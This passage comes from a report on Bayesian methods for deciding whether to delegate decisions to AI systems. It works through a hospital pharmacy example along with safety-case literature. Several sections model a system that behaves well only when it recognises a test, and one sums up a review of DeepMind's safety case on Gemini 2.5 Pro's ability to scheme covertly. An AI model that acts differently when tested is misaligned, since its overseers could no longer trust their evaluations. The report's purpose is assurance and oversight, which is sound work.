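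A robot far from its operators has to make such adjustments itself. *Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that recalculates the risk of a mission while it is under way. In the paper's example, an underwater vehicle inspects six chains that anchor floating wind turbines and cleans them with a water jet if necessary. Cleaning often fails, and very rarely it could cause catastrophic damage.

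For common events, such as a failed cleaning attempt, the method updates a set of priors with each observation. For events that should never happen, or happen only once, it uses partial prior beliefs and looks for the extreme cases, much like conservative Bayesian inference. Both approaches give a range for how often the event occurs. A model of the mission turns these ranges into a range for the probability of mission failure, which must not exceed 5%. Among the plans that meet this limit and stay within the vehicle's remaining energy, the vehicle chooses one that cleans the most chains.

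In the simulated mission, all eight plans were acceptable when the vehicle first tried to clean the third chain. The attempt failed, using energy and lowering the estimated reliability of cleaning, so the vehicle had to rule out one plan. After a second failure only five plans remained, but the third attempt succeeded. If no plan had been acceptable, the vehicle would have skipped the chain, reducing the risk of damage but leaving work for a later mission. Because the demonstration was entirely simulated, it doesn't show how accurate the ranges would be at sea.

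### Adjusting authority step by step

In some recent models, an organization repeatedly revises how much authority it delegates. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) formulates this as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a model for making a series of decisions when the true state of the world is hidden. At each step, the organization updates its beliefs about that state and chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for mixing the AI system's recommendation with one from an established process. It then acts on the mixture. In choosing the weight, it considers how the decision may affect later ones. Mixing suits an investment fund, which can move halfway between two portfolios. A hospital can't partly release a drug, but it could vary the share or the kinds of orders it delegates.

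Dixon compared this policy with five simpler ones, including a fixed weight and a rule based on the AI system's stated confidence. In simulated markets, the policy scored highest when the AI system was unstable, improving or consistently good. When the system was consistently poor, a simpler rule that pulled decisions towards the established process did slightly better. The score measured the kind of objective that Dixon's policy was designed to maximize, so some advantage was to be expected. On risk-adjusted investment returns, the policy tied in average rank with the rule based on stated confidence.

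In further simulations, the policy limited the largest loss to 12.5% when the AI system broke down partway through, compared with 34.8% for following the system without restriction. When the AI system was very good, the policy's caution reduced annual growth from 8.9% to 6.1%. Dixon also replayed historical market data with stored AI outputs, but did not test the policy on a live system.

The model measures the risk of delegating with "Belief-at-Risk", which multiplies uncertainty about the hidden state by how fast beliefs are changing and by the expected loss. If an organization is certain it is in the worst possible state, its uncertainty is zero, and so is Belief-at-Risk. Other penalties in the model may still reduce the AI system's authority in that case, but an alarm based on Belief-at-Risk alone would not go off.

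Banerjee and Raju also try to infer where the risk comes from. Their model predicts how an AI system will interact with its surroundings, measures how surprising the actual result is, and attributes the surprise to the system's data, hardware or model. It can then restrict the part identified as the source. They prove guarantees under stated assumptions and give an illustrative example, not a field test. They acknowledge that behaviour alone may not uniquely identify the source of a risk. A hospital that acted on the wrong attribution could replace the drug database, restore the system's authority and leave the actual fault in place.

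## Reporting how the verdict depends on the assumptions

For the pharmacy system, the same 3,000 clean orders yield a posterior confidence of 95.0% under the uniform prior, 98.6% under the Jeffreys prior, and either 62.3% or 99.3% under the least favourable prior, depending on θ. A hospital board that sees only one of these figures can't tell how much of it came from the test and how much from the prior.

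Most published Bayesian analyses don't show readers how the results depend on the prior. *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines* (Kruschke, 2021) cites a review of 99 applied studies in which 87.9% didn't examine the prior's effect on the results, and a review of 70 epidemiological studies in which 66 reported no such check. Kruschke tells analysts to justify the prior, repeat the analysis with other priors, and state whether any decision changes.

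### Changing the prior and the behaviour set together

An assessor who varies one assumption at a time can miss a large effect. Switching from the uniform prior to the Jeffreys prior raises confidence by only 3.6 points. Under the least favourable prior with θ = 0.9 and ε = 0.0001, adding a 1% probability that the system passes every test but exceeds the threshold in use lowers confidence by only 1.5 points. But if the chief pharmacist adds the same 1% probability to the uniform prior, confidence drops from 95.0% to 3.0%.

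To see why, let w be the prior probability of the added behaviour. Let M be the average likelihood of the clean record under the original prior, and q the posterior confidence without the added behaviour. A system with the added behaviour always produces a clean test record, so its likelihood is 1 and it contributes w to the total. The original model contributes (1 − w)M, and a fraction q of that lies within the threshold. Therefore

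posterior confidence = (1 − w)Mq / [w + (1 − w)M].

The table applies this formula to four priors from earlier sections. Beta(1, 999) is the informative prior that treats background knowledge as equivalent to 998 extra clean orders. The last column gives the largest w at which the system passes the 95% rule.

| Prior on a constant failure rate | Chance of a clean record (M) | w = 0 | w = 0.1% | w = 1% | w = 5% | Largest w that passes |
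|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.03% | 95.0% | 23.7% | 3.0% | 0.6% | 1 in 8 million |
| Jeffreys | 1.0% | 98.6% | 89.8% | 49.8% | 16.1% | 1 in 2,600 |
| Beta(1, 999) | 25% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 94.4% | 81.1% | 0.8% |
| Two-point, θ = 0.9 | 67% | 99.3% | 99.1% | 97.8% | 92.0% | 2.9% |

M is the probability of a clean record under each prior, before the test. The uniform prior assigns equal probability to every number of failures from 0 to 3,000, so the probability of a clean record is 1 in 3,001. Under the added behaviour a clean record is certain, so observing one multiplies the odds in favour of that behaviour by 3,001. Under the two-point prior a clean record was already likely, and the odds grow only by a factor of 1.5. A diffuse prior makes a clean record improbable, so observing one raises the odds of any behaviour that would have made it likely.

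Longer tests of the same kind don't help. With the uniform prior and w = 1%, confidence peaks at 6.5% after about 420 clean orders and then falls.

The collapse happens only if the added behaviour predicts the record better than the original model does. Suppose the chief pharmacist instead adds a behaviour that exceeds the threshold in use but could have any failure rate in tests, with a uniform prior on that rate. A clean record is then as likely under the added behaviour as under the original model, so the probability of the added behaviour stays at 1%. Confidence becomes 0.99 × 95.0%, or 94.1%. The system still fails, because confidence was barely high enough before, but it drops by only about one percentage point, as most people would expect from a 1% doubt.

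The chief pharmacist shouldn't treat the 3.0% as an estimate, because it combines a 1% doubt that someone has thought about with a uniform prior that nobody at the hospital believes. Kruschke recommends a *prior predictive check*, in which the analyst generates results from the prior and compares them with what people expect. The uniform prior predicts an average of 1,500 dangerous releases in 3,000 orders, so the hospital could have spotted the problem before testing anything. Such a prior distorts the result only a little when the hospital is just estimating a constant failure rate, but a lot when it compares that model with a sharply defined rival.

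Kruschke also describes a remedy, which is to update every model on the same small set of representative data before the main comparison. If a pilot had produced 998 clean orders, the uniform prior would have become Beta(1, 999), and a 1% doubt would then leave 94.4% confidence. That figure assumes the chief pharmacist's doubt was 1% after the pilot. If it was 1% before the pilot, the pilot's orders also count in favour of the added behaviour, and the final confidence is 2.4%. To hold a 1% doubt after the pilot, she would have had to start with a doubt of about 1 in 100,000.

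### What an automatic sensitivity check can miss

Statistical software can check for some of this dependence automatically. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, raise the prior to a power close to 1 and measure how far the posterior moves. A power below 1 weakens the prior and a power above 1 strengthens it. They do the same to the likelihood, which resembles having fewer or more observations. The software can usually reweight its existing results instead of repeating the analysis.

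If the posterior is sensitive to both the prior and the likelihood, the prior and the data may be in conflict. If it is sensitive to the prior but hardly to the likelihood, the data are weak compared with the prior. In one of their examples, which resembles the pharmacy, a researcher expects a rare event about once in 1,000 cases and collects 100 observations, all negative. The conclusion remains sensitive to the prior.

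For a beta prior, the scaling changes Beta(a, b) to Beta(αa − α + 1, αb − α + 1). With α = 0.5, the informative Beta(1, 999) prior becomes Beta(1, 500). Background knowledge then counts as 499 clean orders instead of 998, and confidence drops from 98.2% to 97.0%. A colleague who thinks the chief pharmacist gave that knowledge twice the weight it deserved would still pass the system.

However, the check finds nothing when applied to the uniform prior, because a flat line raised to any power is still flat. A behaviour with zero probability also keeps zero probability at every power. The hospital could therefore truthfully report that power-scaling its uniform prior had no effect, even though a 1% doubt would cut its confidence to 3.0%. Kallioinen and colleagues acknowledge both properties and caution that a result without warnings doesn't rule out other kinds of sensitivity.

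Scaling the likelihood is more informative here. Raising it to the power 0.8 is equivalent to observing 2,400 clean orders instead of 3,000, and lowers the uniform-prior result to 90.9%. Scaling the prior is also informative when the list of behaviours includes the troublesome one. With the earlier list of sound, poor and test-only behaviours, raising the prior to the power 1.25 increases confidence from 93.3% to 96.4% and reverses the verdict.

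Kallioinen and colleagues caution analysts against repeatedly adjusting priors until the warnings stop. In one of their cases, a model predicted body fat from thirteen body measurements, and its prior for wrist circumference turned out to be too narrow. Widening it moved the estimated effect from −1.45 to −1.86. They defend the change because nobody had intended the prior to be narrow. They add that changing it after seeing the warning might have been wrong if it had expressed real knowledge. The hospital can follow the same principle by reporting its original prior alongside any replacement.

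### Break-even values

Kruschke's most useful recommendation for a delegation test is to report the smallest prior probability that would produce the decision. Suppose the evidence is 10 times as probable under one hypothesis as under its rival, and the decision requires 95% confidence in the first, or odds of 19 to 1. Dividing 19 by 10 gives minimum prior odds of 1.9 to 1, or a prior probability of 65.5%. The same calculation with 14.9 in place of 10 gives the pharmacy's minimum θ of 56%.

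A similar calculation gives the last column of the table. Setting posterior confidence equal to the required confidence c and solving for w gives

w / (1 − w) = M(q − c) / c.

A hospital that passes the system at 95.0% under the uniform prior is therefore assuming that the chance the system behaves well only in tests is less than 1 in 8 million. Few chief pharmacists would sign a statement of that assumption, although many might sign a report that gives only the 95.0%.

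Under the two-point prior the limit is 2.9%, and people can reasonably disagree about whether w is above or below it. A lower w is easier to defend for a checker that applies fixed rules than for a system built on a recent language model.

The break-even value for one assumption depends on the others. If the chief pharmacist's θ is 0.7 instead of 0.9, the largest w that passes drops from 2.9% to 1.2%, and it reaches zero at a θ of about 0.56. A chart of θ against w can show every combination that passes. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends presenting confidence visually where possible, because the executives who decide on deployment may have little technical background.

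### Doubts outside the formula

The posterior also depends on assumptions built into the formula, such as that the reviewers noticed every failure. Barrett and colleagues study this problem in *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use. They examine a small part of a safety case about AI-assisted cyberattacks. This part has seven components, all of which must hold. To be 95% confident in the whole part, a developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each component.

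They combine the components in two ways. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the components are independent. Adding up the doubts (1 minus each probability) and subtracting the total from 1 gives a lower limit that holds even if the components are dependent. With invented confidences between 60% and 90%, multiplication gives 17% for the whole part, and subtraction gives a lower limit of zero.

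In the pharmacy, suppose the chief pharmacist is 99% sure of each of five claims: that the test orders were representative, that their outcomes were independent, that every test used the current version, that the reviewers caught every failure, and that the log is complete. Multiplying these by the 99.3% from the two-point prior gives 94.4%, and the system fails the test. This calculation is deliberately harsh, since it gives the system no credit if any claim is false. It also gives a higher figure when the analysis is careless. If she had thought of only two of the five claims, she would have reported 97.3%. Barrett and colleagues recognise that more thorough cases tend to score lower, so the product means little without the list of claims used to calculate it.

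Some reviewers express this kind of doubt in words rather than numbers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* assesses a published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. The reviewers considered likelihood ratios too subjective for their main text, partly because the pieces of evidence overlapped, so they used grades from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation" instead. They found moderate support for the claim that the model didn't reliably show high-level stealth on the developer's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment.

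In the pharmacy, w measures the gap between tests and use. If the hospital can't defend a value for w, it can report the break-even value and grade the strength of the evidence in words.

A report should also list the doubts that remain open. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of doubts that gives each one's status, severity and the claim it targets. One doubt, marked unresolved and highly severe, is that an AI system may act faster than its overseers can respond. According to the paper, an open doubt isn't evidence that the case will fail. Under Assurance 2.0, the stricter method that Barrett and colleagues use, a claim is unsupported until someone has refuted each doubt or explicitly accepted the remaining risk.

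The strict rule suits a threshold test better, because the hospital has already said how much doubt it will accept. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains that a qualitative doubt either refutes a claim or leaves it unchanged. A doubt about behaviour that appears only in tests can matter without refuting a claim, so the hospital should give it a probability or a break-even value wherever it can.

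### Contents of the report

The following entries are invented and show what the hospital might write.

| Item | Entry for the pharmacy system |
|---|---|
| Decision and scope | Release routine ward orders without a pharmacist's approval, using version 4.2. The chief pharmacist decides. |
| Threshold and date | At most 1 dangerous release per 1,000 orders, with 95% posterior confidence. Fixed on 2 March, a week before testing. No later changes. |
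| Behaviour set | A constant failure rate, or a clean record in every test with a rate above the threshold in use. |
| Exclusions | Failures triggered by dates, because engineers inspected every rule that uses a date. |
| Priors and reasons | θ = 0.9 for a rate of at most 1 in 10,000, from a review of the dose-limit check. w = 1%, because the system applies fixed rules and the test orders came from the hospital's own archive. Both written before the results. |
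| Data | 3,000 orders from 2,400 patients, no failures. No earlier attempts. |
| Verdicts | Pass at 97.8%. Results under the other priors and values of w attached. |
| Break-even values | θ of at least 56% if w is zero; w of at most 2.9% if θ is 0.9. |
| Re-testing | After any new version or new type of order, after two failures in 5,000 audited orders, or after twelve months. |

Excluding a behaviour needs as much explanation as choosing a prior, because it gives that behaviour a probability of zero. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting doubts about safety arguments, recommends recording why someone dismissed a doubt and what that judgement assumed. If the report excluded a behaviour because the system had no rule that uses dates, this record lets a reader see that the exclusion no longer holds once the supplier adds one.

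The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had trouble with the first and last items in the table. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. They also wanted a justification for how long the case would remain valid and a description of the behaviour that would invalidate it. Betschinske and colleagues note that the car industry standard ISO 21448 requires monitoring in the field, which can include checking the accuracy of the risk estimate made at release. The hospital can check its own estimate by comparing the number of failures in its audits with the number its posterior predicted.

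Kruschke adds that the analyst should publish the data and code, and check that the code runs on another computer. A member of the hospital board could then enter a different prior and see the result.

### When reasonable assumptions disagree

Suppose the chief pharmacist sets w at 1% and the hospital's safety officer sets it at 5%. Both accept θ = 0.9. The pharmacist's confidence is 97.8% and the safety officer's is 92.0%, so they reach different verdicts. Averaging their values gives w = 3% and a confidence of 94.9%, which is just short of the required level and hides the disagreement, as with the experts on the site vehicle.

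Salako and Muhammad point out that deciding by the worst confidence is a special case of *Γ-maximin*, a rule that judges each option by its worst expected result across the allowed priors and picks the option whose worst result is best. Here the rule gives the safety officer's verdict, so the hospital refuses to delegate. This is a sensible default for a threshold test, but it lets anyone block a system by adding a pessimistic enough assumption. The hospital should therefore consider only assumptions that somebody is willing to defend as a complete opinion, including what they predicted about the test. This would exclude the uniform prior with w = 1%.

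Before refusing for good, the hospital should find out how many supervised orders it would take to settle the disagreement. These have to be real orders, since more test orders can't settle it, and pharmacists must still approve every release without the system being able to tell that they do. If the added behaviour fails on 1 real order in 100, the safety officer's confidence reaches 95% after 56 supervised orders without a failure. In the hardest case, where its failure rate is only just above the threshold, he needs about 550. A system that fails on 1 order in 10,000 has a 95% chance of completing those 550 without a failure.

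Supervised orders can settle disagreements about the prior. With w = 1%, about 7,600 orders without a failure would raise confidence above 95% under all four priors in the first table, even in the hardest case. That takes less than four days at 2,000 orders a day. But a good system has only a 47% chance of completing that many without a failure, so the hospital should decide in advance what it will do after one failure.

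Restricting the task helps if the disputed assumption doesn't matter for the part still delegated, as when the site manager delegated driving only in clear weather. If the two colleagues disagree because real chemotherapy orders look unlike the test orders, the hospital can delegate routine repeats and keep chemotherapy with its pharmacists. That restriction achieves little if they disagree about whether the system recognises tests, since the system could also recognise a test made up of routine repeats.

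The hospital has to choose which of several open doubts to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues propose scoring each doubt by adding the probability that it is justified to the confidence gained from refuting it, then dividing the sum by the effort required. Each term can also have a weight. In their example, one doubt is that a new kind of cyberattack might go unnoticed for weeks, which scores 1.38. Another is that managers might resist shutting the system down, which scores 0.85.

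The gains in confidence are only 0.08 and 0.03, while the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.65, so with equal weights, how much each doubt matters has little effect on the score. They recommend testing how the ranking changes with the weights. For a threshold decision, the hospital can start with the doubts that could move its confidence across 95% if resolved.

### Recognising a report that hides its sensitivity

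A report could truthfully say that confidence was at least 95% under all three priors tested (uniform, Jeffreys and Beta(1, 999)), yet the system fails under all three once w is 1%. Readers should therefore look for an assumption that all the tested alternatives share, which here is that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour, and listing many similar priors is an easy way to do that.

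Other warning signs are an undated threshold, an unexplained exclusion, and a sensitivity analysis that never changes two assumptions together. A report may also give the strength of the evidence without any prior probability. Kruschke notes that anyone who decides on that figure alone is implicitly assuming that the two hypotheses started out equally probable.

Readers can check a clean record themselves if the supplier gives them both q and M. If a supplier reports 98.6% confidence but not M, a reader with a 1% doubt can't tell whether to lower that figure to about 97%, as they would if M were 67%, or to 49.8%, as they would under the Jeffreys prior.
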